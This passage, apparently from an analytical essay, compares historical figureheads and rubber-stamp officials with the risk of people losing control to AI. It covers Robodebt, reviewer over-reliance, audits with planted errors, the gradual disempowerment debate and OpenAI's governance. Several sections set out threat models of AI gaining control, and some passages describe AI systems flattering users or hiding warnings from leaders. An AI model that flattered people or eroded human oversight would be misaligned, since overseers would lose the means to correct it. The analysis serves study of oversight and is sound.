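Officials can also give way before a dispute begins. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a president who sends Congress only the bills that most members will accept. Congress passes all of them, but this doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, an unbroken record of agreement in Ostrey could mean that the councillors always give in to Pell, or that Pell asks only for what they will accept. In a real case, the Queen's lawyers obtained changes to the 1973 bill on share ownership that left her no reason to refuse consent.

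Baldwin reports that Dahl later changed his definition of influence to allow for this. From 1976 he asked whether one person's preferences lead to a change in what another person does. A researcher can therefore look for times when the suspected real ruler changes her mind. If Pell turns against the land sale in May and the councillors turn against it in June, although the price and the buyer have not changed, they are probably following her. Letters and early drafts are also useful because they may show what each side wanted before it adjusted to the other.

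Punishing a formal decision-maker can also be a sign that he still has some independence. Bachrach and Baratz argue that having to carry out a threat means the threat has failed. Their example is President Truman, who dismissed General MacArthur in 1951 because he could not get MacArthur to follow government policy. By the same reasoning, Serbia's replacement of Kosovo's member of the Yugoslav Presidency suggests that he still had some independence. A long period without dismissals is harder to interpret, since it is consistent with both complete control and none.

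### The kings in Einhard's ox-cart

For early periods, historians rarely have minutes or private letters and depend on a few witnesses, some of whom worked for the winners. Einhard, a scholar at Charlemagne's court, began his biography of the emperor with the last Merovingian kings of the Franks. In his account, the mayor of the palace did all the governing, and the king had little except his title, long hair and beard. The king sat on the throne and gave foreign envoys the answers others had taught him. He owned one small estate and travelled to the yearly assembly in an ox-cart driven by a cowherd.

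Einhard had a reason to portray the later Merovingian kings as useless, since it made Charlemagne's dynasty look more legitimate. Charlemagne's father, Pippin, had deposed the last of them in 751. Einhard was also born about twenty years after the deposition, and he named the wrong pope as the one who had approved it.

Historians such as Ian Wood and Paul Fouracre have put more weight on the legal documents that the late Merovingian kings issued. In 697 the court of Childebert III ruled against Drogo, a member of Charlemagne's powerful family, in a dispute with a monastery over an estate. About 710 it ruled against Drogo's brother Grimoald, who was mayor of the palace, over market tolls that the abbey of Saint-Denis claimed. Both cases are disagreements of the kind Dahl wanted.

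The judgments don't prove that the king still decided cases. Parties sometimes staged a lawsuit to get a royal document confirming a transfer they had already agreed on, and a rich family could afford to give up some tolls. But the monks evidently thought a judgment in the king's name was worth having.

The evidence from the last decades of Merovingian rule supports Einhard better. When Theuderic IV died in 737, Charles Martel, Charlemagne's grandfather, governed without a king until his own death in 741. His sons put Childeric III on the throne in 743, while facing revolts, which suggests that they found a king useful even if he decided nothing. Einhard was probably right about Childeric but misleading about the kings of fifty years earlier, whom he described as equally powerless. Some historians think that even the ox-cart was an old royal custom that Einhard turned into a joke.

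### A reviewer who approves 98 per cent

Even complete records may not show whether an official in a modern office still makes the decisions. Suppose that software drafts 1,000 decisions on welfare claims, 50 of the drafts are wrong, and an official rejects 20. She may be reading closely and rejecting only wrong drafts. Or she may be rejecting drafts at random to look busy, in which case about one of the 20 would be wrong, since 5 per cent of all the drafts are.

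| | Close reader | Random rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Rejected drafts that were wrong | 20 of 20 | about 1 of 20 |
| Share of all wrong drafts caught | 40% | about 2% |
| Approved drafts that were wrong | 30 of 980 (3.1%) | about 49 of 980 (5.0%) |
| Expected catches among 30 planted errors | 12 | 0.6 |

A manager cannot tell from a reviewer's approval rate whether she reads drafts closely or rejects a few at random. He could find out by planting 30 drafts with known errors among the real ones. A reviewer who rejects about 2% of drafts at random has about one chance in fifty of rejecting three or more of the planted drafts, while a close reader would almost certainly do so. The share she rejects is an estimate of E in Aghion and Tirole's model, the chance that the person with the right to decide knows enough to judge a proposal.

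The manager could also ask a second official to decide some of the cases again from the original files, without seeing the drafts. Starting with the 20 rejections takes the least work, because nearly all or nearly none of them will turn out to be justified. A sample of 200 approved drafts would contain about 6 wrong ones if the rejections were justified and about 10 if they weren't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The manager would still have to check approved drafts to find the errors that got through.

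Many airports already plant errors, using software that adds false images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. This may make screeners more alert than usual, since people find things more often when they expect to. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, volunteers missed about 30 per cent of targets when they appeared in one image in a hundred, but only 7 per cent when they appeared in half the images. An office that plants many errors will therefore overestimate how carefully its staff normally read.

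Catching an error is also not enough if the rejection has no effect. The manager needs to trace what happened to each rejected draft and check that the claimant received a different decision.

### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government used a data-matching program, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Recipients had reported their earnings every two weeks, but the tax office had only yearly totals. The program divided each yearly total evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had correctly claimed benefits. If she could not find her old payslips, she could receive a demand for money she did not owe.

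Officials used to check such mismatches themselves, often by contacting employers. Under the new scheme, the government sent as many as 20,000 letters a week, about the number of cases it used to handle in a year. It wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The program did simple arithmetic, so none of this required AI.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law, but the cabinet approved the scheme without learning of that advice. The ministers were in much the same position as Ostrey's councillors voting on the clerk's three options.

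*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses Robodebt to argue that automated systems can stop bad news from reaching the people formally in charge. Niu thinks the scheme continued long after complaints would have made a manual bureaucracy collapse. This is a guess, and it puts too much of the blame on the automation. Newspapers were reporting the false debts by early 2017, and the national ombudsman investigated that year. But officials had left the legal advice out of the cabinet papers, and the department avoided a court ruling on the method by not appealing when tribunal members overturned debts. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. Bachrach and Baratz would have recognised the officials' conduct as a way to keep an issue off the agenda.

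In Robodebt, unlike the other cases, nobody was secretly deciding who owed money. Dahl's question of who prevails assumes that somebody does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it without anyone or anything else gaining it. Australia's ministers wanted to recover real overpayments. The program sent out debt notices, many of them false, and the ministers had no reliable way of knowing which.

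### Three Chinese precedents

Niu named the trap after the chancellors of imperial China. The emperor had the final say, but he could not read every report from a large country, so power tended to pass to the people who handled the documents.

In 207 BC the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. After that, the emperor could not rely on anyone to tell him the truth. Niu compares this to AI models trained on people's ratings, which can learn to agree with a user who is wrong.

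Under the Tang dynasty, emperors used palace eunuchs to bypass the slow civil service when sending urgent military orders. The eunuchs came to choose which reports the emperor saw first, and a report of famine had less influence if he saw it after approving a campaign. The modern parallel is software that searches a large collection and shows the user only the few documents it ranks highest.

The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 in order to govern alone, but the paperwork was too much for one man. Secretaries began to attach a proposed answer to each report, which the emperor approved in red ink or replaced with his own. Approving took a moment, but writing a different answer meant working through the case. According to the official history of the Ming, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed and dismissed whatever they rejected. Niu thinks officials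 who review fluent AI drafts face the same choice between approving quickly and working through the case.

That passage doesn't prove that the secretaries decided, since they may have proposed what they expected the emperor to accept. They also had rivals in the palace eunuchs, who often held the red brush for him. And at least one Ming emperor did much more than sign drafts. From about 1586 the Wanli emperor resisted almost all his officials over which son should be his heir, and left many of their petitions unanswered. He named the eldest in 1601. The officials won through fifteen years of open protest rather than by drafting his answers.

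Niu also compares ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu checks whether a public database of AI failures lists any incidents and relates this to the country's United Nations score for online government services in the previous year. A rise of 0.1 in the score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. Higher scores were not clearly associated with fewer incidents per inhabitant.

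Niu calls this a plausibility check, and it is a weak one. The estimate comes from 80 observations and has a standard error half its size. A stricter version depends on only six countries, because the other four had no change to explain. The UN publishes its score only every two years, so the yearly figures contain less information than they appear to. The database also includes failures by private companies, and it is unclear why better government websites would keep those out of the news. Niu concedes that a clean record could come from a government that prevents errors or from one that hides them, and the official with the 98 per cent approval rate poses the same problem.

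Niu proposes that a system searching documents on an official's behalf should list the ones it found but left out, with a reason for each. An auditor could then see whether the system regularly dropped one kind of evidence, such as court rulings in favour of claimants.

### Oversight by people who trust the system

Reviewers tend to check less when a system is usually right. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, professional recruiters assessed job applicants with help from an AI system. Those given a better system spent less time on each application and were less accurate than those given a worse one. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved choosing between options. These experiments used older systems, but reviewers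 may check newer ones even less, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

Making people decide for themselves before they see advice can help. In a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, participants relied less on wrong advice when they had to commit to an answer or wait before seeing the advice. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so an office that wants contented staff may drop those designs.

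The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide on welfare benefits or job applications, although this requirement does not apply yet. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, reject or reverse their output, and stop them. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

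These are mostly formal powers, and even an official who rejects drafts at random could have all of them. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the official catches, but the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. If an office also keeps the original case files, an inspector could use the logs to pick a sample and have someone decide those cases again.

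German banks used scores from the credit agency SCHUFA when deciding on loans, and SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides on the loan. To apply this ruling, a judge has to find out how often lenders depart from the score, and why.

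### Counting who can settle a question

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, by RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026), proposes a way to track shifts in power across many decisions. It uses the idea of a decisive coalition, a group that can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A minimal coalition is one that would lose this ability if any member left. The paper suggests tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

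They also describe how AI could reduce human influence. Fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may gain votes or something equivalent, or AI systems may choose which options people see. The table applies these changes to Ostrey's council, where any five of the nine members can pass a motion.

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
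| Nine councillors vote | 126 | 5 | 126 |
| Three councillors decide alone, by majority | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI systems take three of the nine seats | 126 | 5 | 6 |
| AI systems take five of the nine seats | 126 | 5 | 0 |
| Nine councillors vote on options that an AI system has chosen | 126 | 5 | 126 |

A researcher who counts only votes will see no difference between the first row and the last. But no group of five councillors can pass an option that the system never shows them, so to count correctly she would have to know what the system leaves out. Niu's list of omitted documents would be useful here too.

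Moon and Boudreaux describe the end state as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Taken literally, this also fits a body that can act only unanimously, such as Yugoslavia's eight delegations when they voted on the currency, where power was spread too widely. The number of coalitions therefore means little without knowing who is in them, and the rules alone don't show that. For example, a majority of Estonia's Supreme Soviet was a decisive coalition on paper long before 1988. To identify the coalitions that are decisive in practice, a researcher needs evidence of how people behave when they disagree or when a draft is wrong.

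In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests some simpler warning signs: how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions the system handles. He thinks the trend matters more than any single figure because people would lose control gradually. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" for new AI models.

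Planted errors make a trend in overrides easier to interpret. Suppose an office's override rate falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent in a year. If its reviewers still catch the same share of planted errors, the drafts have probably improved. If they catch a smaller share, they are probably checking less.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could return to human decisions. Once a year, an office could switch the system off, have its staff decide a sample of cases from the original files, and record how long they took and how often they were right. Ostrey's council could do the same with the town's accounts before Pell is the only person who remembers how to keep them.

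## Whether human institutions could become the form only in a society run by AI

Ostrey's council can practise keeping the accounts by hand only while it still has people who know how. In the historical cases, whoever held power needed many people to collect taxes, command soldiers and keep records, and those people could refuse. If AI systems did most of that work, a country might go on electing parliaments and swearing in ministers even though people who disagreed with the real decisions could do little about them.

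*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how human institutions could keep their form but lose their power without a coup or any AI system trying to take over. The title refers to humans losing influence as AI replaces them step by step.

### How a state could stop needing its citizens

People influence a state on purpose, by voting or protesting, but they also influence it because it needs them. A government funded by income tax gains when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to educate them. One that fights with conscripts has a reason to offer them political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more than elections, though it is hard to notice because every state so far has needed people.

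AI is expected to weaken governments' dependence on their citizens in several ways. As AI systems do more of the work, more tax revenue would come from the companies that own them. The nearest existing example is a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Its government needs less from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

A government that relies on human soldiers and police cannot badly mistreat the people it recruits them from, because its forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Autonomous weapons would have no loyalty to the population, and AI surveillance could help the government stop a protest before it grew.

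In the last step, ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Citizens might eventually need an AI system to understand the rules they live under.

Each step appeals to whoever takes it. Countries that automate may outcompete those that don't, and automated offices may be cheaper and less corrupt. If the government can control its AI officials, they also don't build their own followings. Augustus had to keep senators content because he needed them to command his legions, but a ruler with obedient machines would not have to keep commanders content.

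By the end of this process, citizens still vote and politicians still sign the laws. But the government could cut back people's rights with little harm to itself, since it would no longer depend on their taxes or service. In Ostrey, the mill already pays two-thirds of the tax. If it also supplied machines to replace the constables, there would be no constable left who might obey the council's order to stop the builder.

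Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the AI companies to pay everyone an income would shift the problem rather than solve it, because people would then depend on a state that did not depend on them.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so the comparison is more worrying for countries whose elected institutions were weak to begin with. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't come from its citizens. But its government still needs them to work, pay tax and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government needed almost nothing from its people.

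### Whether owning the machines is enough

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that people who earned no wages would not stay in charge just by owning the companies. England's landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's capital and control of its politics, but lost its dominance to entrepreneurs. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, which landowners understood less well than farms.

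Old owners' share of the economy also shrinks whenever newcomers keep some of the growth. Suppose people own everything at the start and the economy then doubles ten times. If newcomers keep a fraction L of the growth that the old owners' capital produces, each doubling multiplies the old owners' share by 1 − L/2.

| Growth that newcomers keep (L) | Old owners' final share | Old owners' wealth, compared with the start |
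|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

In the last row the old owners are 58 times richer but control very little. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment", as distinct from the "absolute" kind, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment if AI companies outbid people for land and energy.

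The main reply is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because anyone can copy an AI worker, and governments could tax whatever was left. He also does not see why competition would lead AI systems to own property, since people can let an AI system invest for them without checking its work.

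One weakness in the comparison with the aristocracy is that the factory owners who overtook the earls were people with a legal right to keep what they earned. AI systems generally have no such right, although a company run by an AI system can own things. The newcomers in the table could therefore just as well be human founders, and England's experience is better evidence that new fortunes overtake old ones than that machines will overtake people.

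Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson in the comments that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, so people would depend more on the state if they lived off property. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state today. A commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf said that someone who loses her savings but can still earn wages will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. Kulveit also doubted that income in a person's name gives her much say. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the King's name, but medieval kings could set customs duties and spend the money. A shareholder in an automated company might be in much the same position as today's King.

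The commenter who replied for Kulveit also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Anthropic now plans to list its shares, which would help, but most people have little money to buy them, so if law and property do hold, they protect those who already own a lot.

### Whether the people at the top would lose power too

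Davidson and Kulveit mostly agree that ordinary citizens would lose their bargaining power, but they disagree about presidents, company heads and large shareholders. Davidson thinks these people would keep their power, resulting in rule by a few. He thinks extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than a world in which developers solve the technical problem of alignment (making AI systems do what they are supposed to do) but everyone still loses power.

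His reason is that only a handful of countries and companies lead in AI, and the people running them would see the danger coming. They could ask a truthful AI system whether they were about to lose control, and if the answer was yes, they could change the goals of the systems involved or make an agreement with their rivals.

Kulveit replied that this depends on whom the government's systems obey. If they serve the state as an institution, the human officeholders will end up approving what the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight that change. He also thinks the nominal head of a large organisation is often more its servant than its master. Davidson asked why officeholders would let the systems serve the institution against the officeholders' own wishes, and this question still lacks a good answer.

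Davidson tried to build the strongest case against his own view. In this scenario, customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, and companies stop selling ones that give unwelcome warnings. Governments want systems that justify what they are already doing. Leaders then never hear that they are losing control, like the Chinese emperor whose chancellor had taught the court to call a deer a horse. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Companies need AI systems that tell the truth about things they can check, such as whether a program works, and he thinks that honesty might carry over to things they can't check.

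### Kings who lost their power and kings who gave it up

Kulveit used the King as an example of an officeholder in whose name others act. A commenter under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. The French revolutionaries killed Louis XVI in 1793. In the commenter's account, only after that could Parliament ask British kings politely for the rest of their power. The parallel with AI would be a violent takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others.

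The commenter is right about the seventeenth century, but the later shift of power from the king to the cabinet was much quieter. William IV took Melbourne back as prime minister in 1835 because Peel could not win votes in the Commons, and there is little sign that the king feared for his life. By then Parliament controlled taxation and the legal basis of the army, largely because of the earlier fighting. The British case therefore suggests that an office can lose its remaining power peacefully once somebody else controls money and force. Kulveit and colleagues have to explain how AI systems could gain that control without a fight, and they answer that governments would hand it over for the sake of efficiency.

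Another commenter suggested that some kings and aristocrats gave up power because the best writers of the time persuaded them to. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire partly because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, they might persuade people to give up power too. The commenter doubted this, because good writing would be cheap, and a group that paid for only 1 per cent of the AI writers might still produce work nearly as attractive as its rivals'.

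Some people argue that a peaceful loss of power need not be bad. Many descendants of the English aristocracy live better than their ancestors did, with modern medicine and easy travel, although their families no longer run the country. Some also make a moral argument that if AI systems came to have minds like those that entitle human adults to freedom, it would be hard to justify excluding them just because they are machines. People accept that their children will one day run things, perhaps in ways their parents would not have liked.

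The aristocracy's loss of power is a reassuring example partly because its descendants still had votes, courts and property in a state that needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave it reasons to treat people decently. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people in an automated state would lack that protection. Those people could not easily take power back if things went badly. Nobody yet knows whether any AI system has, or will have, a mind that deserves freedom.

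Davidson argues more modestly that leaving decisions to AI systems with the right aims could give people more of what they want. In Aghion and Tirole's model, α would then be close to 1, meaning the clerk's choices would suit the council almost perfectly, and approving everything would be sensible. But a council that had stopped checking would not notice if α began to fall.

### The five days in which OpenAI's board lost

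If power is going to pass to the owners of AI, the shift should be visible in the companies that build it. In November 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Investors had no right to choose the directors, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

On Friday 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

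The board's legal right to dismiss Altman was never in serious doubt, but the board lost because the company could not operate without its staff. Microsoft had no right to reinstate him, but it had the money and computers to give the employees somewhere else to work. Many of them also had a financial reason to want him back, because they hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The Roman Senate was in a similar position in AD 41, when it had the legal claim to govern but the guard backed a candidate who had promised to pay them.

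The episode only partly fits the owners' position. Power moved from the people who legally controlled the company to a coalition of Altman, Microsoft and the staff, rather than to the largest investor alone, and the staff were essential to that coalition. If AI systems had been doing the research, a threat from 700 people to leave would have mattered much less, and the board might have been able to enforce its decision, provided that it controlled the passwords and the computers. Automation could therefore strengthen a formal office that human staff could otherwise defy.

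By September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting how much of their research was done by AI. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, under human supervision. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

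These are the companies' own figures and descriptions, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. This evidence also does not establish who decides. Researchers may set the priorities by choosing from a list that an AI system wrote, as Ostrey's councillors chose among the clerk's three options. It would help to know how often the researchers reject the list and whether the work then changes.

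### Who controls the companies now

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. When the change took effect, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

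The Foundation's right to appoint the board does not depend on how many shares it holds. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* mistakenly treats shares as votes for directors when it infers from the 26 per cent stake that the Foundation has given up nearly three-quarters of its control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also attached conditions to the restructuring, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the Foundation has a veto over new model releases.

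The weakness is that the two boards are nearly the same. The Foundation's eight directors can dismiss the Group's directors, but seven of the eight, including Altman, also sit on the Group's board. The exception, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the Group's meetings without a vote. A second director was due to give up a Group seat within a year of the change. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the Foundation's directors are supervising the company or approving their own decisions.

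Altman argued in June 2026 that AI should spread widely rather than end up with a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). But a board of eight has the right to choose his company's directors.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes a different arrangement at Anthropic, based on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. An independent trust will elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders will therefore have little control over the company, although they will own much of it.

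In both companies, a small group of trustees, founders or nonprofit directors holds legal control, while most of the money comes from other people. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test comes when serving the public becomes costly, and neither group has yet faced that test. OpenAI would pass it if the Foundation blocked a profitable model that managers wanted to release and the decision held despite objections from staff and Microsoft.

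### What a revival would have left to work with

The earlier revivals depended on people who could change sides. Samurai from Satsuma and Chōshū fought for the emperor of Japan, and army units in Moscow went over to Yeltsin in August 1991. Dicey's explanation of why ministers obey conventions also relies on officers and bankers who do not want to break the law.

Automation could remove officials' power to bring down a ruler by deserting. Suppose Ada Pell needs 100 jobs done to run Ostrey, and she loses control if 30 of them stop. If people do all the jobs, one each, 30 officials would have to desert to bring her down. If machines do 40 of the jobs, half of the remaining 60 officials would have to desert. If machines do 70, all 30 remaining officials would have to, and if machines do 71, Pell would keep control even if every official deserted.

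This assumes that the machines keep running by themselves. If they depend on two technicians, those two can stop more work than all the constables could together. But Pell can watch and reward two people more easily than a hundred. Automation might let each remaining worker do more damage by defecting, while making it less likely that anyone defects.

| What earlier revivals used | Example | What automation would change |
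|---|---|---|
| A familiar name | The emperor of Japan | Very little |
| Settled boundaries | The Soviet republics | Very little |
| A legal claim | Kerr's power to dismiss Whitlam | The claim would survive on paper, but AI systems might interpret the law |
| Staff who could do the work | The Soviet republics' ministries | Skills would fade as people stopped using them |
| Money that the ruler did not control | Russia's refusal to fund the Union in 1991 | There would be less of it if most tax came from a few AI companies |
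| Officials and soldiers who could change sides | Moscow in August 1991 | There would be fewer with every job that machines took over |

The conditions that need no upkeep are the most likely to survive. An automated state might therefore have a parliament that everyone recognises as the lawful government, but no one who could carry out its orders.

It is unclear how quickly people would lose the necessary skills. In a simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) found that the loss became irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. Nobody has tested the simulation's assumptions against real institutions, so these figures are not a forecast. Such a loss is plausible, though, since Caligula's voters had lost the habit of free elections after only 24 years.

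Human staff did not always side with the formal institution. The guard in AD 41 and OpenAI's employees both used their power to refuse cooperation against the body with the legal right to decide. A machine that obeyed the law might serve such a body better. If Ostrey's mechanical constables were built to follow the town charter, the council's vote would stop the builder without any constable having to risk his job.

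Whoever could rewrite the constables' instructions would then hold the real power. A town could divide that power by requiring the council, a judge and the manufacturer to agree to every change, much as Yugoslavia's Presidency needed five votes to give the army an order. This could narrow the gap between formal and effective power, but only if the three could check that the machines followed the approved instructions.

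### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Davidson thinks people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it appears, because it is slow and they will understand it better later, perhaps with the help of AI. This is a good argument as long as people still have the means to respond. Those means include staff who can do the work and soldiers who can refuse orders. Both would be disappearing in the meantime, so a country that waits should at least keep them.

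Davidson also complains, fairly, that Kulveit and colleagues are too abstract. He wants specific examples of harmful things that competition would force leaders to do, and an estimate of how strong the pressure would be. A historical study could supply part of this by comparing governments that came to need fewer taxpayers or soldiers, because of oil, foreign aid or new weapons, with similar governments that still needed their citizens. If the first group did not cut back rights more than the second, the central step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument would look much weaker.

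Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major company decisions AI systems make, how much money the systems spend without supervision, and how complex new laws become. These figures would show how much work had moved to AI, a shift Davidson expects and mostly welcomes. To learn whether power had moved too, researchers would need the tests that apply to any formal decision-maker, which use planted errors and open disagreement.

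If Davidson is right that formal power and ownership are enough, leaders who see that an AI system is working against their interests should be able to change or stop it, even at some cost to their company or country. His position would be hard to defend if several leaders tried and failed, or if they all decided that their rivals left them no choice but to keep the system running. Kulveit's position would be hard to defend if governments automated most of their administration and their police, and those police still obeyed a court that ruled against the government.
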